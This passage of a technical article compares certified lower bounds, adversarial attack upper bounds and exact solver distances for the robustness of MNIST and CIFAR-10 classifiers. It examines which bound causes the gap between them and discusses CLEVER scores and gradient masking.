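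The CIFAR-10 rows provide less evidence about depth because the seven-layer network also has half as many neurons per layer as the six-layer one. Its ℓ∞ ratio is lower, but the difference could come from the change in depth, the change in width or both.

CROWN narrows these intervals only a little. Zhang and colleagues computed CROWN radii for the same networks, images and targets, so these radii can replace Fast-Lin's in the ratios.

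| Network, with CROWN | Ratio, ℓ∞ | Ratio, ℓ2 | Ratio, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 16.4 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 20.3 |

A verifier would have to certify a radius of about 0.065, more than six times CROWN's, to bring the ℓ∞ ratio of the four-layer MNIST network down to 2 with the same attack result. This is possible only if the true minimal distance is at least that large. The linear programs that Weng and colleagues solved for comparison lowered the ℓ∞ ratio only slightly, from 4.2 to 3.8 on the two-layer network and from 6.7 to 6.1 on the three-layer one, and were impractical for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

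The ratio varies with the norm. It is lowest in ℓ2 on all three MNIST networks and highest in ℓ1 on all three CIFAR-10 networks. These figures don't show why, because the ℓ1 results use a different attack, and a weaker attack could produce the same pattern as a looser certificate. The ratio also depends on the verifier. On the two-layer network, using Fast-Lip instead of Fast-Lin lowers the ℓ1 ratio from 4.4 to 3.4.

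### Narrower intervals in 2019

A year later, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reported much narrower intervals. Salman and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances for ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images on small convolutional and fully connected networks. They trained most architectures three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and with Wong and Kolter's certified training, which minimises a provable bound on the loss.

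PGD with a search over ε gave the upper bounds. The lower bounds came from Wong and Kolter's fast method, which computes the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and from the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. This relaxation requires solving linear programs for every neuron. The paper's experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, so these measurements cover few images.

The table gives their median percentage gaps on MNIST as ratios. The first number in each cell comes from the fast bound and the second from the tightest relaxation. In the first four convolutional networks, k scales the number of filters and the size of the fully connected part.

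| MNIST network | Ordinary | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 9 hidden layers of 100 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 4.0 / 2.8 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | 3.9 / 2.7 | 6.5 / 4.8 | – |
| Convolutional, k = 1 | 2.4 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
| Convolutional, k = 2 | 3.2 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 1.5 / 1.3 |
| Convolutional, k = 4 | 3.6 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.2 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
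| Convolutional, k = 8 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 | – |
| 2 narrow convolutional layers | 3.0 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| 4 narrow convolutional layers | 6.4 / 4.7 | 1.6 / 1.6 | – |

In Salman and colleagues' summary of the MNIST results, the attack distance is 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius after ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times after certified training. These ranges fit the results for the tightest relaxation. With the fast bound, which is the one most people would have enough compute to run, the ratio reaches 6.5.

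The reported range for CIFAR-10 is 1.5 to 2. The medians for individual networks vary slightly more, from 1.3 to 2.1 with the tightest relaxation and 1.5 to 2.4 with the fast bound.

The tightest relaxation improved every MNIST median but never closed the interval. Some of the smaller gains are hard to measure because the slow method's search had a tolerance of 5 per cent. For four of the MNIST networks, the slow method's average radius is almost exactly 1.05 times the fast method's, so the recorded gain may be a single step of the search, and the true gain may be somewhat larger.

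### Why the two studies differ

A difference in verifiers cannot be the reason the 2018 ratios are so much larger, because Fast-Lin and the fast bound of 2019 are the same computation. Depth alone cannot be the reason either, because Salman and colleagues' ordinarily trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons has a smaller ratio than Weng and colleagues' four-layer MNIST network.

Comparing the average bounds for these two networks shows where the difference lies.

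| MNIST network | Average r_low | Average r_up | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 15.8 |
| Salman and colleagues, 9 hidden layers of 500 | 0.0126 | 0.0458 | 3.6 |

The ratios differ by a factor of 4.4. Differences in the attack upper bounds account for a factor of 2.8, and differences in the certified lower bounds account for a factor of 1.5.

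One possible cause is the choice of target. Weng and colleagues attacked a random class, while Salman and colleagues bounded the distance to any wrong class, which is smaller. The effect is probably modest, because the certified radius on Weng and colleagues' three-layer network was only 21 per cent larger for a random class than for the runner-up class. A more distant target raises both bounds, so part of its effect cancels in the ratio between them.

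The attacks and the trained weights also differ. Carlini and Wagner's attack may have returned looser bounds than PGD, or the larger networks may have had decision boundaries farther from the inputs. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both attacks on both sets of networks.

The choice of statistic makes little difference on MNIST, where the nine-layer network above has a ratio of averages of 3.6 and a median ratio of 3.9. It matters more on CIFAR-10, where the ordinarily trained networks have ratios of averages from 2.1 to 2.7 and median ratios from 1.7 to 2.4. Even the ratios of averages are far below the 14 to 21 reported in 2018.

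On CIFAR-10, the most obvious difference between the two studies is their networks. Weng and colleagues used fully connected networks with five to seven layers of at least 1,024 neurons, while Salman and colleagues used small networks with two convolutional layers. Because the networks differ in type, depth and size, the comparison doesn't show that convolutional networks are easier to bracket. Chance also affects the 2019 figures more, because they come from ten images per dataset.

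### Depth, layer size and training

Comparisons within one study are cleaner, because the images, attack and verifier stay the same.

In Salman and colleagues' results, the ratio varies most regularly with layer size. On MNIST, as k goes from 1 to 8, the ratio with the fast bound rises at every step, from 2.4 to 4.1 after ordinary training and from 1.8 to 2.8 after adversarial training. After certified training, it stays near 1.5 for the three sizes they measured.

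For untrained networks with random weights, the ratio on MNIST was 3.0 at k = 1, 3.6 at k = 2 and 4.7 at k = 4. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 1.8 to 3.3 over the same range. Larger layers can therefore widen the interval even without training. But the three ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks have ratios of 1.8, 2.4 and 1.7 in order of size, so the ratio doesn't always increase with size in trained networks.

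The effect of depth depends on how the network was trained. Going from two to nine hidden layers of 100 neurons raises the ratio from 2.1 to 2.8 after ordinary training, from 1.6 to 4.0 after adversarial training and hardly at all after certified training. Doubling the number of narrow convolutional layers more than doubles the ratio after ordinary training but leaves it unchanged after adversarial training. (The second comparison isn't purely about depth, because the fully connected layer doubles in size too.)

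Adversarial training narrows the interval for the convolutional MNIST networks and the shallow fully connected one, but widens it for both nine-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 it narrows two of the four intervals and widens the other two. Certified training gives the narrowest interval for every MNIST architecture that Salman and colleagues tried it on. On CIFAR-10 its ratios with the fast bound are between 1.7 and 2.1, no better overall than those of the other networks.

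Adversarial training narrowed the interval for two MNIST networks tested by Weng and colleagues. Training with PGD at ε = 0.3 raised Fast-Lin's average radius for random targets from 0.022 to 0.173 on a three-layer network and from 0.0082 to 0.112 on a four-layer one. Pixel values span a range of 1, so any image that the network assigns to the target class lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and gives an upper bound without an attack. The ratio of the average upper bound to the average lower bound is therefore at most 5.8 for the three-layer network and 8.9 for the four-layer one, compared with 6.7 and 15.8 after ordinary training. A real attack would probably show a larger reduction.

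The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound can fall while the difference between them grows. For the convolutional MNIST network with k = 1, adversarial training raised the average lower bound from 0.014 to 0.082 and the average upper bound from 0.040 to 0.143. The ratio fell because the lower bound grew by a larger factor, but the difference more than doubled, from 0.026 to 0.061.

### Inputs left undecided at a fixed budget

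Salman and colleagues also measured the share of undecided images at fixed budgets on the MNIST test set, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Images that a network already gets wrong count as successfully attacked.

The last column of the table shows results from mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a complete method, with a time limit of one hour. Because of the limit, MILP can also leave images undecided.

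| Training | ε | Fast bound | Tightest relaxation | MILP, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46% | 45% | 41% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 27% | 17% | 5% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 55% | 46% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The three ordinary rows describe the same network. With the fast bound, the undecided share rises and then falls, because at 0.05 more than half of the images are either misclassified without an attack or broken by PGD. With MILP, the undecided share keeps rising over this range as more queries time out.

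The adversarial and certified rows describe separate networks, each trained at the budget in its row, so they don't isolate the effect of ε. The last row also shows that a poor classifier can have a small undecided share, since that network misclassifies 68 per cent of the unperturbed images.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly this share can depend on the verifier. The paper tests two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One network was trained using a semidefinite bound on its gradient, and the other using Wong and Kolter's method. The two verifiers are Wong and Kolter's linear bound and a semidefinite relaxation, which is slower but can represent relations between neurons through products of their values.

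| Training | PGD succeeds | Linear bound certifies | Semidefinite bound certifies | Undecided, linear | Undecided, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite gradient bound | 10% | 42% | 88% | 48% | 2% |
| Wong and Kolter | 12% | 82% | 88% | 6% | 0% |

For the first network, changing only the verifier, from the linear bound to the semidefinite method, reduces the undecided share of images from 48 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the images left undecided by the linear bound were therefore robust. The linear bound does much better on the second network, whose training was designed around it. Someone who used only this bound would conclude that the second network was far more robust, although the semidefinite method certifies the same share of images for both.

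The semidefinite method took an average of 329 minutes per image. Maleki and colleagues reduced this by trying the linear bound first and using the slower method only on the remaining images. The average fell to 191 minutes for the first network and 59 minutes for the second, with no loss of certificates.

In a harder test on the first network, the slower semidefinite method missed some images that the linear bound certified, because its solver failed to converge on them. The linear bound certified 14 per cent of the images, the semidefinite one 22 per cent and the two together 36 per cent. Attacks showed that at most 48 per cent could be robust, so 12 per cent remained undecided with both methods and 26 per cent with the semidefinite one alone.

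Given enough time, a complete verifier decides every case. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports a decision for each of the first 100 test images on five adversarially trained networks. Its method, BaVerLy, groups images that activate similar neurons and analyses each group jointly from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy checks the suspect image separately and continues with the rest. The table compares its total running time with that of MIPVerify, which verifies the images one at a time.

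| Network | ReLUs | ε | Robust, of those correctly classified | MIPVerify, hours | BaVerLy, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 0.03 | 98 of 100 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.1 | 69 of 88 | 27.9 | 19.3 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 84 of 92 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 80 of 92 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 7,144 | 0.001 | 49 of 50 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

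The exact answers also show how many robust images a fast verifier fails to certify. DeepZ, whose bounds equal Fast-Lin's, certified 56 of the 69 robust images on ConvSmall. Even a perfect attack would leave the other 13 undecided, or 15 per cent of the 88 correctly classified images.

These complete results depend on the budgets. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, so the ball contains no other 8-bit image. Larger budgets soon take much longer to verify. On ConvSmall, MIPVerify took about 80 seconds per image at ε = 0.05 and 19 minutes at ε = 0.1, though the two tests used different images.

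In the verification competition VNN-COMP, a timeout leaves a task undecided. The share of timeouts depends on the images, budgets and time limits in each benchmark, so it is not an estimate of the undecided share on an ordinary test set.

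## Finding out which bound causes the width

An interval ratio of 4 could mean that the certificate covers only a quarter of the true distance, that the attack's best perturbation is four times too large, or something in between. Once an exact solver has computed r*, the ratio splits into two factors:

r_up / r_low = (r_up / r*) × (r* / r_low).

The attack factor, r_up / r*, and the certificate factor, r* / r_low, are both at least 1. The attack factor is 1 if the attack has found the nearest adversarial example, and the certificate factor is 1 if the verifier has certified the whole distance. In the two-neuron network, where r* = 0.5, an attack result of 0.6 and a certified radius of 0.3 give an attack factor of 1.2 and a certificate factor of 1.67, whose product is 2. The certificate is therefore further from r* than the attack result is.

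The difference r_up − r_low splits similarly, into r_up − r* and r* − r_low. The bound that contributes more to the ratio can contribute less to the difference. For example, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 and a true distance of 0.4, the certificate factor is 4 and the attack factor is 2.25, but the attack contributes 0.5 to the difference and the certificate 0.3. Stating which split a percentage refers to avoids this ambiguity.

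### Two small networks with known distances

For MNIST networks with two and three layers of 20 neurons, Weng and colleagues published lower bounds from Fast-Lin, upper bounds from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and exact ℓ∞ distances from Reluplex. Each figure is an average over 100 images, so the factors between them are ratios of averages.

| Layers | Target class | Fast-Lin | Exact | Attack | Certificate factor | Attack factor | Certificate's share of the difference |
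|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 2.17 | 1.06 | 90% |
| 2 | random | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.51 | 1.04 | 94% |
| 2 | least likely | 0.0448 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 2.61 | 1.05 | 93% |
| 3 | runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 2.68 | 1.13 | 83% |
| 3 | random | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 2.98 | 1.19 | 78% |
| 3 | least likely | 0.0304 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 3.44 | 1.07 | 91% |

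The certificate causes most of the width in every row. Both factors are larger for the three-layer network, but this may be chance because there is only one trained network per depth.

Fast-Lin's shortcuts account for little of the shortfall. When Weng and colleagues solved a linear program for every neuron instead, the average radius for random targets rose only from 0.0309 to 0.0319 on the two-layer network and from 0.0229 to 0.0246 on the three-layer one. The certificate factors were still 2.4 and 2.8, so most of the shortfall comes from the linear relaxation itself.

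These networks are tiny, and the split may be different for larger ones. The four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer has a ratio of 15.8, but nobody has published the exact distances needed to split it between the two bounds.

### How exact solvers find the distance

Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It encodes the network as linear constraints, with special rules for the ReLUs, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. For random targets, a binary search over budgets with Reluplex took an average of 38 seconds per image on the two-layer network above and 11.6 hours on the three-layer one. Fast-Lin took 3 milliseconds on the two-layer network and 6 milliseconds on the three-layer one.

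A second approach describes the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. With input limits l and u, the constraints are

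h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 0 the constraints force h = 0, and with a = 1 they force h = z, so they describe the ReLU exactly. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle that Wong and Kolter used. The solver starts with this relaxed problem. If the smallest margin is not positive, it picks one switch, solves the problem with that switch fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and repeats this for any case that remains open.

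In the two-neuron network with ε = 0.4, this takes five linear programs.

| Switches fixed | Smallest margin in the relaxed problem |
|---|---|
| none | −0.2 |
| neuron 1 off | 0.2 |
| neuron 1 on | −0.2 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0.2 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 0.2 |

Every case at the end of a branch has a positive margin, so the solver has certified a radius of 0.4, which is beyond Fast-Lin's limit of 1/3. The solver can instead compute r* directly by minimising the norm of the perturbation, subject to a change of prediction. This objective is linear for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and quadratic for ℓ2.

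Tjeng and colleagues found minimal distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Their solver, MIPVerify, first computes limits for each neuron with fast interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for the neurons that these limits leave unstable. It also drops any rival class that provably cannot have the highest score.

The number of unstable neurons affects the running time much more than the total number of neurons. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. After Wong and Kolter's certified training, an average of 121 ReLUs were unstable and a query took 3.5 seconds. After adversarial training, 546 were unstable and a query took 136 seconds. The largest network they tested had 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were unstable, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of CIFAR-10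 images. However, that network misclassified 73 per cent of the unperturbed images, and finding those errors requires no search.

GeoCert (2019) and LayerCert (2020) work with the flat-sided regions on which the network is linear. GeoCert starts in the region that contains x0 and keeps a list of the region's faces, sorted by distance from x0. It repeatedly crosses the nearest face and adds the faces of the region behind it. When the nearest item on the list is a piece of the decision boundary, its distance is r*. In the two-neuron network, all four regions touch x0, so the search looks at all four and stops at 1/2. If GeoCert runs out of time, the distance it has reached is a certified lower bound. LayerCert solves fewer optimisation problems by using the fact that each layer subdivides the regions of the previous layer. Both methods have to visit the regions near x0, and the number of these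 regions can grow exponentially.

All these solvers need piecewise-linear networks, and in the worst case all of them take exponential time.

### How close attacks come to the exact distance

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to check Carlini and Wagner's attack. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, once ordinarily and once adversarially, and tested ten images with nine target classes each. For each of the 90 combinations, the attack gave an upper bound, and Reluplex narrowed the interval until it was less than 0.001 wide or time ran out.

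| Training | Norm | Solved, of 90 | Average attack distance | Average exact distance | Average improvement per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 12% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 12% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6% |

For the ordinary network in the ℓ1 norm, Reluplex solved only six cases, too few to support a conclusion.

The first row covers only the 38 cases that Reluplex solved, an unusual subset of the 90. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 over those 38 cases and 0.063 over all 90. Reluplex therefore finished mainly where an adversarial example was close, and the attack may do better or worse on the rest.

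Some of the attack's errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the exact distance was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's, which corresponds to an attack factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to local minima. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found that example, but taking random steps before the descent helped little. If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on that image for other classes too. For one image of a 9, the exact distances were 21 to 47 per cent smaller than the attack's.

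Exact distances can also show whether a defence has made a network more robust or only harder to attack. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both the original and the adversarially trained network, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with training, and the average attack distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18. Both grew slightly more than fourfold, so adversarial training did make the network more robust on average. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the exact distance fell, by an average of 13 per cent.

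To study where PGD fails, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images of four certifiably trained MNIST networks by exact distance r* and ran PGD once per image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when r* was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as r* approached the budget ε. When r* is close to ε, only a small part of the ball is adversarial, so fewer starting points lead there.

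This matters less for r_up than for a count of successes at one budget. If r* is 0.098 and PGD fails at ε = 0.1, the image counts as a miss. PGD may still succeed at 0.11, which would make the attack factor only 1.12.

### Splitting the gap at a fixed budget

At a fixed budget ε, the bounds bracket the robust error instead of r*. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some perturbation within ε. Attacks give a lower bound on it and certificates give an upper bound, the reverse of their roles for distances. The gap between the two bounds consists of vulnerable images that the attack missed and robust images that the verifier failed to certify.

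*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports the true robust error for four MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Salman and colleagues trained each network with Wong and Kolter's certified method at the budget shown, and MIPVerify determined the robustness of every test image within an hour.

| ε | PGD finds | True error | Tightest relaxation | Fast bound | Attack's share of the gap, tightest relaxation | Attack's share, fast bound |
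|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 28% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 89% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% | 75% | 22% |

At ε = 0.3, the tightest relaxation is 0.32 percentage points above the true value, while PGD is 2.56 points below it. With this relaxation, a stronger attack could therefore narrow the gap more than a tighter certificate could. With the fast bound, the certificate causes 73 per cent of the gap, so which bound to improve depends on the verifier. It also depends on the network, because at ε = 0.1 even the tightest relaxation causes more of the gap than PGD does.

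Tjeng and colleagues' results for a small convolutional network, also with certified training, follow a similar pattern. PGD accounted for 16 per cent of the gap to Wong and Kolter's bound at ε = 0.1, 14 per cent at 0.2, 25 per cent at 0.3 and 42 per cent at 0.4. At ε = 0.4, PGD found a robust error of 39.2 per cent, while the true value was 49.0 per cent and the certified bound was 62.5 per cent. PGD therefore missed a fifth of the images that counted as errors, so one shouldn't assume that the attack is nearly exact.

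The table splits the undecided shares from the previous section by cause, in percentage points of the test set. The fast bound was too loose if MILP certifies an image that the bound could not, and the attack was too weak if MILP finds an adversarial example that PGD missed. The cause is unknown for images on which MILP timed out, which happened often for networks without certified training.

| Training | ε | Gap between PGD and fast bound | Attack too weak | Bound too loose | Unexplained |
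|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 25.05 | 0.10 | 21.63 | 3.32 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 55.48 | 0.06 | 27.18 | 28.24 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.02 | 0.00 | 5.35 | 40.67 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 9.23 | 0.01 | 7.62 | 1.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 27.03 | 0.05 | 21.71 | 5.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 55.48 | 0.39 | 36.97 | 18.12 |

In four of the six rows, the conclusion holds whatever the unexplained images turn out to be. For example, the loose bound causes at least two thirds of the gap for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1. For the ordinary network, it causes at least 49 per cent of the gap at ε = 0.03, but at ε = 0.05 the cause remains almost entirely undetermined.

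The tiny figures for the attack are not evidence that PGD is nearly perfect on these networks, because the images it missed may be among those on which MILP timed out. PGD tends to miss images whose r* is just below ε, and solvers tend to be slowest when r* is close to ε.

The subtraction is also slightly rough, because a solver with a time limit can leave an image undecided that a method needing less computation proves robust. Tjeng and colleagues found this with an MNIST network that another group had trained using a semidefinite bound. MILP left 16.45 per cent of the 10,000 test images undecided, but the other group's verifier had certified 372 of those images. Combining the two results lowers the upper bound on the robust error from 30.81 to 27.09 per cent.

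### When no exact answer is available

If r* is unknown, one can put more computation into each bound and see which one moves. If the lower bound rises from r_low to r_low′, the certificate caused at least r_low′ − r_low of the original gap. If the upper bound falls from r_up to r_up′, the attack caused at least r_up − r_up′. The remaining gap, r_up′ − r_low′, could be due to either.

For the two-neuron network, suppose the operator norms give a lower bound of 0.25 and an attack finds the perturbation (0.8, 0). Fast-Lin raises the lower bound to 0.333, and bisecting the attack's perturbation lowers the upper bound to 0.55. Of the original gap of 0.55 (0.8 − 0.25), at least 15 per cent was therefore due to the certificate and at least 45 per cent to the attack, with 39 per cent still unattributed. The exact shares are 45 per cent for the certificate and 55 per cent for the attack, so the movements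 of the bounds, which differ by a factor of three, overstate how much worse the attack was.

A bound that stays put proves nothing, because its method may have reached a limit of its own. Both kinds of bound have done this in cases where the exact distance is known:

- On the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the linear programs took about 600 times as long as Fast-Lin and raised the average radius by only 3 per cent. The true distance was still 2.4 times as large.
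- In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, random steps barely improved the attack, even though some of its perturbations were more than 40 per cent too large.

Gradient masking can also make an attack's bound loose, and running the same attack with more steps or restarts may not improve it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the usual definition, which is that a defence masks gradients if the network "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. It found that seven of the defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on this effect. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes the usual response as designing a stronger attack for the suspect network, which is slow, and it is often not obvious how to do it. Changing the method used for each bound is therefore more informative than running the same method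 for longer.

By this standard, the 2018 measurements on large networks leave the cause of nearly all of the gap unknown. On the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the gain from linear programming explains only about 3 per cent of the gap between the bounds.

If a complete verifier can handle even one query, a good budget to test is the geometric mean of the bounds, √(r_low · r_up). If the verifier certifies that budget, the certificate factor is at least as large as the attack factor, and if it finds an adversarial example, the opposite holds. In the two-neuron network, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.6, so the budget is 0.424. The verifier certifies it, which agrees with the factors of 1.67 and 1.2 from the beginning of this section. A timeout leaves the question open. Anyone running this test on many images should also count the timeouts, because the images a solver finishes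 may not be typical, as in Carlini and colleagues' experiment.

### CLEVER, an estimate without a certificate

CLEVER scores, which need no solver, offer another way to guess where r* lies. The method starts from the Lipschitz bound min(g(x0)/L, R), where L is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within radius R. Fast-Lip computes a guaranteed upper limit on L, but CLEVER estimates L from samples:

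1. Draw a batch of random points in the ball, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest norm.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve for maxima that has a finite upper end, to the batch maxima.
4. Use the upper end as L.

Computing the score requires only gradients, so it works on networks far too large for the verifiers of 2018. In the two-neuron network the score happens to be exact. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is 2 in three of the four regions, so the samples give L = 2 and the score is 1/2, provided R is at least 1/2.

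On Weng and colleagues' networks with 20 neurons per layer, the average CLEVER score was between 53 and 57 per cent of the average exact distance for every depth and target, closer than any of the certified bounds. For the four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average score was 0.079, between Fast-Lin's lower bound of 0.008 and the attack's upper bound of 0.130. If the true average distance is at least 0.079, the looseness of Fast-Lin's bound causes at least 58 per cent of the gap between the two bounds on that network.

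The score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Random samples can miss the steepest part of the ball, and if the resulting L is too small, the score is too large. This can happen for individual images even when the average score is below the average exact distance.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example in which the estimate fails completely. A staircase function is placed in front of the network and rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER then treats the margin as constant and returns R, however large R is. In the two-neuron network with R = 5, the rounding changes r* only from 0.5 to 0.498 but would raise the score from 0.5 to 5.

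The theory behind CLEVER assumes that the network is Lipschitz continuous. A staircase function is not, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples still almost certainly miss them. Rounding on a computer can unintentionally have a similar effect, for example when a saturated sigmoid's gradient becomes zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens and, as Goodfellow points out, its score is only an estimate of a bound. A user with a high score therefore cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

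Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the CLEVER score for designers who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER uses the logits, the network's outputs before the softmax, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. Its random samples are also likely to fall outside a small region with masked gradients. For a staircase or similar layer, Weng and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the layer as usual in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the layer left its input unchanged.

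They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with 100 images, either reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 or applying JPEG compression. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores.

| Target class | No added layer | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The masking layers did not raise the scores, so BPDA handles masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows the cause of the masking and can remove it may get reasonable estimates. The reply does not provide a way to detect unknown masking, such as masking that arises in training.

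BPDA also weakens the link between the score and r*. The score then uses an estimate of how fast the original network's margin changes, but the added layer can enlarge a perturbation before it reaches that network. With 3-bit colour, raising a pixel from 31 to 32 on the 8-bit scale moves the rounded value from 0 to 32. So even the exact L for the original network would not give a valid lower bound for the network with the added layer.

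## Why the lower bound is loose and how to tighten it

On most of the networks whose exact distances are known, the certificate causes more of the interval's width than the attack does. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* names three sources of looseness in certificates that relax a network layer by layer:

- **Separate relaxation.** The verifier gives each neuron its own limits l and u and relaxes its ReLU over that interval, which ignores how the inputs of neurons in the same layer depend on each other.
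- **Accumulated error.** The limits for each layer rest on the relaxation of earlier layers, so a loose limit early in the network loosens all the later ones.
- **Unstable neurons.** A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no relaxation, but every unstable one adds some error.

Relaxing each neuron separately ignores how the neurons' inputs depend on each other. In the two-neuron network, the inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each range from −2ε to 2ε, so the verifier allows every pair (z1, z2) in a square. Only pairs with |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2ε can occur, and these fill a diamond with half the square's area.

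A larger ε makes all three problems worse. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer whose input at x0 is m, and let k be the sum of its absolute weights. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, its limits are m − kε and m + kε, so it becomes unstable once kε exceeds |m|. From then on, the triangle that replaces the ReLU has area

|l|·u/2 = (k²ε² − m²)/2.

With m = 1 and k = 10, the neuron is stable up to ε = 0.1. The area is 1.5 at ε = 0.2 and 7.5 at ε = 0.4, so doubling the radius makes it five times as large.

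These errors spread to later layers. Suppose we add a neuron with input h1 + h2 − 1.2 to the two-neuron network. The sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 2ε, so the new neuron stays off up to ε = 0.6. The relaxation only bounds the sum by 3ε, so the neuron counts as unstable once ε exceeds 0.4. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that incomplete verifiers commonly lose more precision as networks get deeper or ε gets larger.

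The number of unstable neurons also depends on how a network is written. If z lies between 1 and 3, a neuron that outputs max(0, z) is always on. The expression 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) has the same value but contains two unstable ReLUs. ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator that Ladner and colleagues describe, destabilises neurons without changing the network's function, so r* stays the same while the proof gets harder.

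### The convex relaxation barrier

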